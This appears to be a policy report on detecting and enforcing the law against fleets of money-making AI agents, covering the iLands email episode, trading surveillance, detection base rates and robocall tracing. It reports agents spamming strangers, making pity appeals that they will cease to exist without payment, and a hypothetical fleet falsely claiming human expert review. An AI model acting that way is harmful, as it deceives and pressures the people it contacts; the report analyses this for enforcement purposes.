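# Enforcing the law against AI agents that make money on their own: detection, liability and action at scale

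## AI agents that earn money and the people behind them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, placing orders or making payments, without a person approving each step. Some agents aim to make money. They offer services, pitch to strangers, trade and buy, and one person can run thousands of them at once. Much of this is lawful. When it is unlawful, a regulator has to notice the activity, trace it to a person, decide whether that person or a company that supplied the AI is liable, and then act against many agents without bringing a separate case over each one. Regulators faced earlier versions of this problem with spam, robocalls, ticket bots and automated trading.

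### How an agent earns

Definitions of an agent differ on borderline cases. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, defines agents in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) as increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly affect the real world. A service that only looks things up does not qualify. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 products, and includes only systems that choose their own tools, make at least three tool calls without human help, and can change things outside themselves.

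In an AI agent, a program sends a language model the goal, the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns a next step, such as an email to a named person. The program sends the email, adds any answer to the record and calls the model again, until the agent reaches its goal or the budget runs out. To earn money, the agent also needs an account or wallet that can receive it, and somebody willing to pay. None of this requires a specialist firm. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, tools, a scheduler and messaging channels.

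In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier printed an email from a sender that introduced itself as an autonomous agent running on Anthropic's Claude. The sender wrote that it had a server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75, a metered budget for using the model, and 24 hours to bring the wallet to $10. The obstacles it described were captchas, websites that refuse traffic from data centres, a forum that deletes posts from new accounts, and payment services that take two days to pay out. No identity check stopped it. A job market built for AI agents admitted it without questions, but the only task quick enough to be useful required a stake of $13.27 for a pot of $10.50. This account rests on the sender's word alone, and when a reader suggested that a person might be posing as a bot, Schneier answered "Possibly".

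### The chain of actors

Several parties are involved when an AI agent earns money, and each sees only part of the activity. The operator is the person or firm that runs the agent and takes its earnings (EU law calls a professional operator a deployer). "Provider" can mean either the company that supplies the model or the one that supplies the finished agent product, called the agent developer here. Intermediaries are the businesses an agent needs to earn money.

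| Actor | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests and replies across all its customers, but rarely the payment or the delivery | A single request, or a customer's access |
| Agent developer, if it also hosts the agents | Each agent's instructions, actions and balance | One agent, one function such as email, or all agents |
| Operator | The goal, the income, the replies | Its own agents, at any time |
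| Email, web hosting and phone companies | Volume, origin, complaints from recipients | Messages, sites, servers |
| Payment processors and banks | The account holder, amounts, disputed charges | Payouts and accounts |
| Marketplaces and brokers | Listings or orders, and the account behind them | Listings, orders, accounts |

The first two rows can be blank. If an operator downloads an open-weight model and runs it under OpenClaw on a private machine, no model provider or developer can see what the agent does. Where there is a host, its contract often lets it act. For example, AI Agent Store's *Terms of Service* allow it to throttle, stop or put to sleep the running agents of a customer who exceeds the plan's limits. Hosts write such clauses to protect themselves from high bills, but the same controls would also be useful to a regulator.

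The chain can also include people whom agents hire. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines a marketplace where agents automatically recruit workers across 46 countries and pay them through escrow. The workers see a description of the task but not its purpose.

The AI Agent Index concludes that this layering makes it less clear who is accountable, since a developer often controls only some of what shapes an agent's behaviour. The DRCF calls this the "many hands problem". That fairly describes the typical product, but one company can also control most of the layers, as the best-documented case of 2026 shows.

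### The iLands emails

iLands is a platform on which users create AI agents and the company supplies what the agents need to act online. In September 2026 those agents became notorious for emailing strangers. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, describes the design: agents write to journalists, lawyers and academics, offer small services for small sums, and can spend what they earn on the computing they run on. One offered to fact-check an article for $20. Another claimed to watch exposed surveillance cameras and offered to describe the footage for a fee.

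The financial figures come from a statement by the founder, Kaixin Tang, that Smith (2026) reposted. Agents pay their running costs in "tokens", at about 1,000 to the dollar. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens ($3 to $10) and spends about 230 a day, so its starting balance lasts between two and six weeks. At zero it enters "Deep Rest", which Tang describes as recoverable. More than 27,000 agents were on the platform at the time, and 173 of them were in Deep Rest. At those rates, all the agents together cost about $6,200 a day to run, and Tang said the company was covering a lot of that.

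Recipients have documented the emails well. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Ernie Smith counted more than a dozen pitches in three days, at around $25 each, all from an iLands address. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who writes on AI consciousness, told Koebler he had received roughly 40 in a week, most of them asking for money in some form. Codega's *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* (2026) recounts how an agent named Valdris asked the games site Rascal to announce its five-page *Dungeons & Dragons* adventure. Two agents wrote to the makers of DB Pro, a database program, after finding the product in a discussion thread and reading its website, and both volunteered that they were AI.

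Other parts of the story rest on the senders' or the company's word. Tang told Sebo that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. No outsider has confirmed that, and even if it is true, somebody designed a system in which agents have running costs, an email account and a reason to find customers. Tang's identity is also uncertain. Smith thought Tang was a real person with a background at the technology company ByteDance, but Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, could not verify this.

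The agents' appeals to pity deserve the same caution. An agent called Yun, whose profile picture showed what looked like a child, told Tangermann that its token budget meant it had to find work to survive. Tom's Guide reports that another agent asked Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, to fund its continued existence. But Tang says that an agent that runs out of tokens can come back.

Earnings appear to be tiny. On October 23, 2026, iLands claimed on its website to have 77,508 active agents, of which 5,210 had posted or otherwise acted on X. The successes it featured include a $105 contract to improve a business's local visibility, $100 for the rights to two songs, and $25 for a history of a railway tunnel. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Kudzu, an agent from outside iLands, wrote to Koebler that its creator had spent $147.17 on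 computing and that it had earned nothing.

Either the user or iLands could be considered the operator. The user creates the agent, but the agent's income largely pays for computing that iLands sells. iLands also developed the agent product, hosts it and supplies the sending address. After the complaints, the company was able to add an unsubscribe link for every agent at once, and Koebler confirmed that it had. The operator of AI Village, an earlier project whose agents also emailed strangers, was easier to identify. The programmer Simon Willison traced an unwanted thank-you note to the project and found that a named non-profit, Sage, ran it and had published the agents' original assignment to raise as much money for charity as they could. Other agents may not be traceable in this way.

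### Lawful business and the main misuse patterns

None of the three jurisdictions prohibits a business merely because software runs it. An agent that states a price, delivers what it described and stops messaging people when asked is an automated freelancer, even if people find it annoying. It is hard to fault one iLands agent, for example, that sells songs from a public page and takes payment only after both sides have agreed.

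A misuse pattern is the same unlawful way of making money, repeated by many agents or operators. Five of them matter most.

Deceptive selling covers false claims about what is being sold, who is selling it or why the buyer should pay. Writer Beware's *Production Companies, Literary Agents, Foreign Languages* describes AI-written emails that falsely appear to come from real literary agents, praise an author's work and direct the author towards a fake editor. An AI agent's false claim that it will cease to exist without $20 could also count, if the agent is selling something.

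Laws on unsolicited bulk messages vary. The US CAN-SPAM Act permits a first commercial email without consent but requires honest headers, a postal address and a working way to opt out. UK and EU rules generally require prior consent when the recipient is a private individual. Smith accused iLands of ignoring CAN-SPAM. The unsubscribe link came late, which supports his accusation for sales pitches, but an email that only asks a philosopher about consciousness is probably not commercial.

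Fake engagement means reviews, followers, clicks or views that falsely appear to come from interested people. Tom's Guide's *The internet is dying* reports on a network of more than 200 sites filled with AI-written articles to collect advertising revenue. A site's operator can legally publish dull articles, but commits fraud by selling advertisers an audience of bots.

People have long used simpler software for the remaining two patterns. Market manipulation includes spoofing, which is misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Evasion of purchase limits means using many accounts or disguised connections to buy more than a seller allows, typically concert tickets for resale. The iLands emails provide no evidence about either pattern.

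### What changes with thousands of agents

People committed all five before language models existed. The first advantage of running many agents is that an operator can cover the costs with so few sales that a human swindler would give up. At Tang's figure of 230 tokens, an agent costs about 23 cents a day, so a single $20 sale pays for 87 days of attempts by one agent, or one day of attempts by 87 agents.

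Speed matters most where agents deal with markets or with each other. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) note in *Virtual Agent Economies* that such systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for a person to supervise. They warn that interacting programs can cause harm before anyone steps in, citing the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse widely attributed to automated trading.

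Older defences are least ready for the change in the text of the messages. According to emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, Spamhaus, whose blocklists many email providers use, treats mail as spam when it is sent at scale without permission and with substantially similar content. Nearly all the emails Sebo received opened with a reference to his research, and a thousand such messages can have the same purpose but hardly a sentence in common. M3AAWG, an industry body, has shifted its attention to bulk mail that is made to look like personal correspondence. That description fits these messages better but is harder to measure.

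An operator who keeps a banned agent's instructions and customer list can easily restart it. A new name, profile and email address cost next to nothing, so the operator loses little when a platform closes one copy of the agent, whereas the same ban would ruin a human seller's reputation.

### The regulators, and what it takes to prove a pattern

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, including most unlawful commercial email. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates calls and text messages. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices trading in shares and other securities, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) does the same for futures and other derivatives. State attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer laws.

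In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law and can fine firms without first going to court. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms and pursues market abuse. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates the use of personal data and unsolicited marketing, and Ofcom regulates telecoms and online safety. These four regulators make up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). They agree that existing rules apply to AI agents, and note that a single retail agent could concern all four at once.

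In the European Union, the European Commission supervises the largest online platforms and the providers of general-purpose AI models. National consumer authorities handle deceptive selling, and national data protection authorities handle the misuse of personal data. National financial regulators pursue market manipulation, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates their work.

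For any of them, a pattern is proven once at least one contested case has established both the facts and their illegality. A settlement is not enough, because it usually binds only the party that signed it and often includes no admission. Complaints, however many, show only that people were unhappy. A contested case tests the evidence of what the agents sent, why it was false or unlawful, and why the operator is responsible for it. A regulator pursuing a second operator can then concentrate on showing that the conduct is the same. Press coverage of iLands establishes what arrived in people's inboxes, which is far from proving a pattern.

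### An invented operator with 5,000 agents

Suppose one person runs 5,000 agents, each under its own name. The agents email small businesses, offering a $20 research report checked by a human expert. No expert exists, and the buyer receives generic text. Each agent makes two sales a month, bringing in $40. About $7 of that goes on computing, at the rate Tang gave, and $3 on payment and hosting fees, leaving about $30 per agent. The operator nets about $150,000 a month, or $1.8 million a year.

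The example assumes that the operator does well. Nobody has documented a fleet of this size earning this much, and the agents that sold honestly in 2026 mostly earned nothing. But each agent needs to deceive only two buyers a month, and falsely claiming that a human expert is involved may well bring in more sales than telling the truth.

A single agent's case hardly justifies sending a letter, because a business lost $20 and may not have noticed. But the scheme as a whole takes money 10,000 times a month. Closing 100 of the agents would cost the operator $3,000 for each month they stayed closed, but replacing them at iLands' starting balances would cost a one-time $300 to $1,000.

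## Detecting large-scale automated activity

A regulator could easily fail to notice a scheme like the invented operator's, which is spread thinly over 5,000 names.

### Complaints

Consumer regulators rely heavily on complaints. In the United States, the FTC collects them in Consumer Sentinel, a database that other law enforcement agencies can search. A good complaint includes the message and a record of the payment, and the person who filed it may later testify. But complaints measure annoyance better than harm. The iLands emails caused a public row although the agents earned very little, while a business that buys a fake research report may never learn that no expert checked it.

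If one in 200 of the operator's 10,000 monthly sales leads to a complaint, the regulator receives 50 complaints a month. Since each agent makes only two sales, there is about an 88% chance that no two of those complaints name the same agent. In that case, a database sorted by seller would show 50 seemingly unrelated sellers with one complaint each. Analysts would have to sort by what the complaints have in common, such as the price, the promise of a human expert or the account that received the money. Many complaint forms do not ask for the receiving account, and many victims could not identify it.

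### Trading records

Securities regulators can search trading records without waiting for a victim to notice anything. American brokers have long answered regulators' questions on "blue sheets", which were paper forms until the late 1980s and have been electronic since. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that blue sheets cover only executed trades. They omit orders that a trader changed or cancelled, and spoofing depends on cancelled orders.

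The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) fills that gap for US shares and listed options. The SEC proposed it in May 2010, three weeks after the flash crash, and the exchanges reported it complete in July 2024. Exchanges and brokers report when an order originates, where they send it, and whether anyone changes, cancels or executes it. Each firm gives the order its own number, and a central system links these numbers so that an analyst can follow the order from the customer's broker to the exchange. The system also gives each customer a single code across all brokers and accounts.

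The SEC badly underestimated how much data the CAT would collect. In 2016 it expected 58 billion records a day, but by 2024 the CAT was taking in 154 trillion events a year, or about 610 billion per trading day. Automated quoting accounts for much of this increase. The median number of options quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. The SEC had also expected annual costs of about $55.8 million, but the exchanges' initial budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. They cut the 2026 budget to about $156 million, or roughly one dollar per million events at 2024 volumes.

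### Finding a manipulation pattern in order data

Suppose the highest bid for a share is $10.00 and the lowest asking price is $10.02. A trader enters an order to sell 500 shares at $10.02. A fraction of a second later, the trader enters four orders to buy 5,000 shares each, at prices from $9.99 down to $9.96. Other traders' programs treat this as a sign of strong demand, and one of them buys the 500 shares. The trader then cancels all four buy orders. Traders call this version of spoofing "layering" because the false orders sit at several prices.

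Blue sheets would show one ordinary sale of 500 shares. The CAT would show at least ten events: five new orders, one execution and four cancellations. An analyst can search for this pattern by taking each execution and adding up the shares in opposite-side orders that the same customer cancelled within, say, a second. Here the cancelled orders total 20,000 shares against 500 sold, a ratio of 40 to 1.

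A single episode that looks like spoofing does not prove spoofing, because honest traders cancel most of their orders, and a dealer who has just sold shares will often reprice everything at once. The analyst therefore looks for repetition, and then for signs that an honest strategy would not produce: large orders that almost never execute, that switch sides whenever the trader wants to buy instead of sell, and that stay open much longer when no small order is waiting on the other side. If this pattern appears several hundred times in a month, accident is a poor explanation. Proving what the trader intended is a separate task, and the outcome of the criminal spoofing cases depended on it.

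The method depends on accurate clocks. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC proposes keeping most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time and checking them before the market opens and during the day. Under that standard, one firm's clock could still run 50 milliseconds fast and another's 50 slow, so if two firms report events less than 100 milliseconds apart, an analyst cannot be certain which came first.

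### The CAT's legal and funding position

Investigators can use the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to find a pattern of trading, but it no longer includes the name of the person behind it. In January 2026 the SEC approved an amendment that ended the collection of customer and account details, including names and addresses. Investigators can still follow one customer's code across the market, but must then get the name from a broker, either by a manual request or through the blue sheets that the CAT was meant to improve on.

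Funding has been the other problem. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's order on how to pay for the system. The *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) of CAT LLC, the company the exchanges set up to run the system, therefore assumed no income. It listed a reserve of $119.1 million and expenses of $156.4 million, so the money would run out by the end of September 2026.

The SEC approved a new funding model on March 16, 2026, in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026). Eight days later the American Securities Association, a trade group, challenged that model too. FINRA (2026), the brokers' self-regulatory body, set the fee for May to December at $0.000001 per share, or one cent for every 10,000 shares traded. CAT LLC expects about $15.1 million in fees for the year, according to its revised *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026). That would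 not cover three months of cloud hosting, so most of the cost has to come from the reserve.

The SEC has also let the exchanges delete data older than three years, according to regalert.today's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). The SEC generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so the order records of an older scheme could be deleted before a case begins.

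On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Under the plan described in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026), the SEC would repeal Rule 613, which requires the exchanges to run the CAT. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data directly to the SEC or a company it chooses, and Congress would fund the system. Comments are open until January 25, 2027. The current system continues in the meantime, although a separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require it.

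Congress could decline to pay, or could pay less in some years. But the proposal would end the recurring dispute over which firms owe what. The SEC also intends to keep the same data, which suggests that it finds the record useful.

### Algorithm tags in the EU and India

EU rules require firms to record which algorithm was responsible for a trade. Under MiFID II, the main EU law on financial markets, trading is algorithmic when a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement. Trading venues must be able to identify such orders. A firm's transaction reports name the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and, in a separate field, the one that controlled the execution. The firm gives each algorithm its own code, which it uses consistently and never reassigns.

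An analyst can separate one misbehaving program from the rest of a large firm's trading. However, the EU has no single database of orders like the US Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). National regulators receive reports of executed trades, while each venue keeps its own order records for at least five years and hands them over on request. To find a scheme that uses several venues, regulators have to request order records from each venue as well as analyse the data.

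India has extended tagging to retail investors who trade through software connected to their broker, under rules that the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) set in a February 2025 circular. Exchanges supply an identifier for algorithmic orders, and investors must register their own algorithms if they exceed ten orders per second, a threshold set by the exchanges. Brokers are responsible for the algorithms they allow. The rules have applied to all brokers since April 2026. A company that sells "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user cannot see or reproduce, must register as a research analyst, keep a report on each algorithm and register it again if the logic changes.

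A trading agent built on a language model would surely count as a black box, but these rules fit it awkwardly. The same code can trade quite differently after someone changes its written instructions or the provider updates the model, and it is unclear when such an agent becomes a new algorithm that needs a new tag. Tags also depend on honest labelling, although a false label can itself be a violation and is often easier to prove than manipulation.

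### Why commerce by agents has no equivalent record

Nearly all US share trading passes through registered brokers and venues that must report every order in the same format. An agent's sales of research reports don't pass through a comparable reporting system. The intermediaries involved each hold only part of the record, use different formats, keep data for different periods and share no number that would link a pitch to its payment. Proposed agent identifiers, which would be attached to an agent's actions, are meant to provide that link.

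Payment data is the closest thing to a general record but, like the old blue sheets, it shows only completed transactions. It omits the thousands of pitches that failed and what the seller promised in those that succeeded. A card network would see 10,000 monthly payments of $20 to the hypothetical operator, perhaps spread over several merchant accounts, but nothing in the payments would reveal that the human expert did not exist.

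A regulator could in theory require a version of the securities markets' Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) for commerce. It would have to include private correspondence, because that is where the deception happens. The CAT holds much less and has still met fierce resistance. The head of the American Securities Association, quoted by Randall, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". If names and addresses were too much for a database of share orders, a central archive of business email has little chance of being accepted. Regulators will more likely have to ask each intermediary for its share of the records and combine them.

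### Reports from platforms and providers

Some intermediaries must report suspicious activity. Banks must report suspected money laundering, and EU and UK market abuse rules require trading venues and brokers to report suspicious orders as well as suspicious trades. Reporting duties for ordinary online selling are much weaker, and regulators depend largely on what companies choose to disclose.

Deezer, a French music streaming service, reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, meaning that bots or other artificial means had produced them to collect royalties. Deezer labels AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations.

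Those figures depend on two separate judgements. Software examines the audio to decide whether a machine made the track, and Deezer then judges from listening patterns whether the audience is real. Making a track by machine is lawful, and even when fraud was at its worst, about 15% of streams of AI-generated tracks came from apparently genuine listeners. Treating every such track as fraud would therefore have punished some musicians who had done nothing wrong. The figures also omit any AI track that the detector missed. They are still useful because they show that a category with so few listeners attracts so much fraud. A regulator could hardly have learned this from complaints, because listeners lose nothing when a bot plays a song and the musicians who lose royalties cannot see why.

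A model provider could sometimes detect a fleet more easily than anyone else. The hypothetical operator's 5,000 agents might send varied emails, but the instructions sent to the model with every request would be nearly identical. Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of misuse by their own customers, but these reports are voluntary and selective, and they don't cover privately run open-weight models. An agent developer such as iLands has another reason not to report misuse, because its business depends on the agents' activity.

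### Whistleblowers

Insiders can explain what a record leaves unclear, such as why a trader cancelled an order or who wrote a false claim. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million, and the CFTC has a similar programme. EU law protects whistleblowers from retaliation but does not require rewards.

A fleet of agents may have no insiders to report it. If a firm employed 5,000 salespeople to lie about a human expert, one of them would probably blow the whistle within weeks, but one person running 5,000 agents has no staff who could do so. The people closest to the scheme would be employees of a hosting company or payment processor, or workers the agents hire, and they may know too little to be useful witnesses. However, the fleet's written instructions and logs can be more precise than a witness's memory, if a regulator obtains them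 before the operator deletes them.

### Test purchases and undercover operations

An investigator can also buy the product. To test the hypothetical operator's reports, the investigator could order research on a company that does not exist. A human expert should notice, but an unchecked model might well describe the company's market position. Fifty purchases would cost $1,000. If the investigator chose the agents at random and all 50 sent unchecked reports, then with 95% confidence fewer than 6% of the fleet's 5,000 agents deliver what they promise. The difficulty is getting a list of the fleet to choose from, which requires some other source to have linked the agents already.

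The FBI went much further in an operation against wash trading, in which one party, or several working together, takes both sides of a trade to make an asset look popular. It created a cryptocurrency company and token called NexFundAI and waited for firms to offer their services. The IRS's *Eighteen individuals and entities charged in international operation targeting widespread fraud* (2024) reports that prosecutors charged 18 people and companies, and that the authorities seized more than $25 million in cryptocurrency and shut down bots that had traded about 60 different tokens. Prosecutors charged three trading firms, ZM Quant, CLS Global and MyTrade, over NexFundAI and a fourth, Gotbit, over a similar scheme for other clients. Despite the token's name, the case concerned conventional trading bots, not AI agents.

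The operation produced direct evidence of purpose, which analysts usually have to infer from thousands of trades. One defendant had told a prospective client that "we have to make [the other buyers] lose money in order to make profit."

Convictions followed fairly quickly. MyTrade's founder pleaded guilty in October 2024. CLS Global also pleaded guilty, and the Justice Department's *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Sentenced for Cryptocurrency "Wash Trading"* reports a sentence of $428,059 and three years' probation, during which the firm may not take part in US cryptocurrency markets. Gotbit agreed to shut down and forfeit about $23 million, according to the Justice Department. The department's *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm “Gotbit” and Founder Sentenced for Market Manipulation* reports that Gotbit's founder, Aleksei Andriunin, was sentenced to eight months in prison. Prosecutors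 had asked for 15 months, and Reuters' *Russian cryptocurrency firm founder avoids further US prison time for fraud* (2025) reports that he would serve no more time in a US prison.

The FBI then repeated the method with several more tokens. The IRS's *Ten foreign nationals charged in an international operation targeting cryptocurrency market manipulation* (2026) names ten executives and employees of four firms, including three from Gotbit. Singapore extradited three of the ten, and two others had pleaded guilty and been sentenced by the end of March 2026. According to the release, all the schemes followed a similar pattern.

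Investigators who pose as customers can expose several sellers at once, and they can reuse the method after it becomes widely known. It mainly catches firms that advertise to strangers, because an operator who runs bots only for its own benefit has no reason to take on a client. The convictions of Gotbit, CLS Global and MyTrade's founder all rest on guilty pleas, so the evidence was never tested at trial.

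Bait for agents that sell by email could cost much less than a token. A regulator could create a few hundred fictional small businesses, each with a website containing one invented detail, and save the email they receive. A message that praises the invented detail must come from a person or program that read the site. If many senders with different names make the same false offer to these businesses, the regulator can start a list of senders to investigate. Anti-spam groups have long monitored unused email addresses in much the same way.

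### The base-rate problem

Software can screen far more accounts than investigators can, but even a detector that seems accurate can make many mistakes. In a marketplace with 1,000,000 accounts, of which 0.5% are abusive, one operator could own all 5,000 abusive accounts. A detector that catches 95% of abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would flag 4,750 abusive accounts and 9,950 honest ones.

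| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Honest | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,700 | 985,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 32% of the flagged accounts are abusive (4,750 out of 14,700). The detector wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts, and there are so many honest accounts that this 1% outnumbers the entire fleet. If abuse were ten times rarer, the abusive share of flagged accounts would drop below 5%. At the original rate of abuse, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 0.05% of honest accounts, a twentieth of its current error rate, for nine in ten flags to be correct.

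Automatic suspension on this basis would shut out two honest sellers for every abusive account. Appeals would help, but reviewing all 14,700 flags at 15 minutes each would take 3,675 hours, or about a year's work for two people. Whether a seller appeals is also a poor sign of honesty, because an operator's agents can write 4,750 plausible appeals in an afternoon, while a small trader who is busy or discouraged may just leave. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users complain about suspensions and does not allow platforms to decide those complaints by automated means alone.

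The response to a flag should match the strength of the evidence. A single flag could justify limiting new messages, briefly delaying a payout or requesting identification, but permanent closure should require more evidence. If a second detector with the same error rates also had to flag the account, the share of correct flags would rise from 32% to about 98%, but only if the two detectors' errors were independent. Two programs that analyze the same sales text tend to wrongly flag the same honest sellers. A test purchase or a payment record is a better second check because it draws on different facts.

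Narrowing the pool first also helps a lot. Among streams of AI-generated tracks, at Deezer's highest fraud rate of 85%, more than 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Abusive accounts run by one operator tend to share something, such as a bank account. If most of the 4,750 correctly flagged accounts pay into a few bank accounts, while the 9,950 honest ones pay into thousands, sorting the flags by destination would quickly separate the two groups. An operator who knows this will spread the money across more bank accounts, which costs more than inventing new names.

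### Regulators' own use of AI

Regulators have begun to use AI agents too. Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the UK's FCA, said in a speech on June 24, 2026, that the FCA was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the system would draw on a billion rows of data a day, alongside supervisors' judgement, to tackle market abuse faster. In its 2026/27 work programme, the FCA also plans to use generative AI to streamline supervision and sort information that firms send in.

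The FCA is only exploring such an agent and has not shown that it finds abuse that existing tools miss. But an agent could help staff sort through alarms. If ordinary software raised a false alarm on just one row in a million, a billion rows a day would still produce 1,000 false alarms. An agent could collect the trading history and relevant news for each alarm and suggest which ones a person should review. The same base rates apply to its suggestions, and its errors would be harder to spot if staff saw only the cases it passed on.

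Regulators are turning to automated screening partly because of staffing. The FCA already regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms, and PYMNTS expects about 60,000 more businesses to come under its anti-money-laundering supervision. *CFOs’ Old Controls Face an SEC Armed With AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the SEC as bringing fewer cases while putting more weight on analytics, anomaly detection and the tracing of financial flows. Better screening may help the SEC choose those cases well, but it will not increase their number unless the agency also has investigators and lawyers free to pursue what the software finds.

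## Tracing an agent to a responsible person

A regulator that has found a suspicious group of accounts has nobody to question or sue until it links the agents' acts to a person. It can then ask whether that person is legally responsible. American telephone regulators have long dealt with this problem in robocalls. A robocaller, like the operator of AI agents, can reach strangers cheaply under a false name, and the calls usually pass through several companies before anyone answers.

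### How carriers sign calls

Caller ID is easy to falsify, so the FCC requires US carriers to use STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards under which carriers add a digital signature to their calls. The signature is a code that a carrier computes from the details of the call, using a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that carrier and that nobody has altered the details.

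Suppose a roofing firm phones a homeowner. The firm's carrier picks one of three attestation levels based on what it knows about the firm. Bird's *What is STIR/SHAKEN, and what are attestation levels A, B and C?* defines the levels. Level A means the carrier can vouch for both the customer and the customer's right to use the number. Level B means it can vouch only for the customer. Level C means the call came from elsewhere and the carrier can vouch for neither. The carrier puts the level, the number and its own name into a small file, signs the file and sends it with the call, along with a link to its public key. The homeowner's carrier uses the key to check the signature and can consider the result when deciding whether to block the call.

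An industry body, the Governance Authority, sets the conditions under which carriers can sign calls. Its administrator gives each approved carrier a token, which the carrier presents to one of 11 certification authorities to get a certificate (FCC, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor*, 2026). Certificates expire, so a carrier that loses its token eventually loses the ability to sign.

The signed file does not contain the caller's legal name. A regulator learns from it which carrier to ask.

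### Following a call back to its source

The Industry Traceback Group (ITG), a consortium run by the trade association USTelecom, starts with the carrier whose customer received the call and asks which company handed the call over. It then asks that company the same question, and continues until a carrier names the customer who placed the call.

The FCC's *Notification of Suspected Illegal Traffic* (2026) describes a trace that failed. On May 1, 2026, three employees of Blue-Grace Logistics received calls on their personal phones from someone who claimed to work in the company's IT department and wanted internal emails. The caller ID showed the company's own toll-free number. The ITG traced the calls to RGTN USA, a New York company that had brought them into the US network. RGTN had received them from TheSwissXperts, a carrier with a Swiss address, which had received them from GUGUcompany.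 The trace ended there because GUGUcompany did not reply.

The FCC could still press the nearest company within reach. It warned RGTN that other carriers might permanently block all its traffic if it did not deal with the apparently illegal calls. The FCC had also found that RGTN received other suspicious calls from TheSwissXperts, including robocalls about invented Amazon purchases and a false emergency report that led about 500 conference guests to evacuate a New Jersey museum. A trace that never reaches the caller can therefore be useful, especially if several traces pass through the same company.

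The ITG traced 3,737 suspected unlawful robocalls in 2024, according to figures published by the FCC, and an average trace passed through 5.9 companies. It identified 699 carriers, 94 of which did not respond. In 84% of completed traces, the caller received a warning or lost service, up from 69% in 2023. Traces that pass through more companies are more likely to fail. If each company answered 97% of the time, a trace through six companies would succeed only about 83% of the time.

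The FCC's strongest sanction against a carrier is to remove it from the Robocall Mitigation Database. Each carrier's entry must certify its use of STIR/SHAKEN and describe what it does to prevent illegal calls. Other carriers must refuse calls from any company without an entry, so removal cuts a carrier off from American phones. The FCC removed more than 1,200 carriers in a single action in August 2025, and it did not need to identify any of their callers first.

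### The fake-Biden calls

Two days before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed a number belonging to the household of a former chair of the state's Democratic party. By February 6, the state's attorney general had named a Texas company, Life Corporation, as the source of the calls.

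Life Corporation's carrier, Lingo Telecom, had signed the calls at level A although the caller had no right to the number, so the signature made the calls look more trustworthy than they were. But it also linked Lingo to the calls, and in August 2024 Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and check its customers more carefully.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls. His name became public later in February, after the man who had made the recording spoke to NBC News. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for falsifying the caller ID. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of state criminal charges in June 2025, even though he had been identified as the person behind the calls.

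### What the telephone system has not achieved

The call-blocking company YouMail estimated that Americans received about 52.8 billion robocalls in 2024, down from about 58.5 billion in 2019, before large carriers had to sign calls. Those totals include lawful calls such as appointment reminders. The ITG's 3,737 traces in 2024 amount to about one for every 14 million robocalls, although one traced call often represents a much larger campaign.

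USTelecom's *Illegal Robocalls and Call based Fraud* (2025) reports that some telemarketing campaigns "dried up entirely" after enforcement based on tracebacks. USTelecom runs the ITG and so has an interest in reporting success, but the evidence has also held up in court. According to USTelecom's *Industry Traceback Group’s Work Leads to Federal Conviction of Telemarketing Scammer*, an ITG representative testified at a criminal trial that ended in a conviction. Callers have adapted by choosing particular victims instead of dialling everyone. The ITG traced 1,408 targeted live calls in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023.

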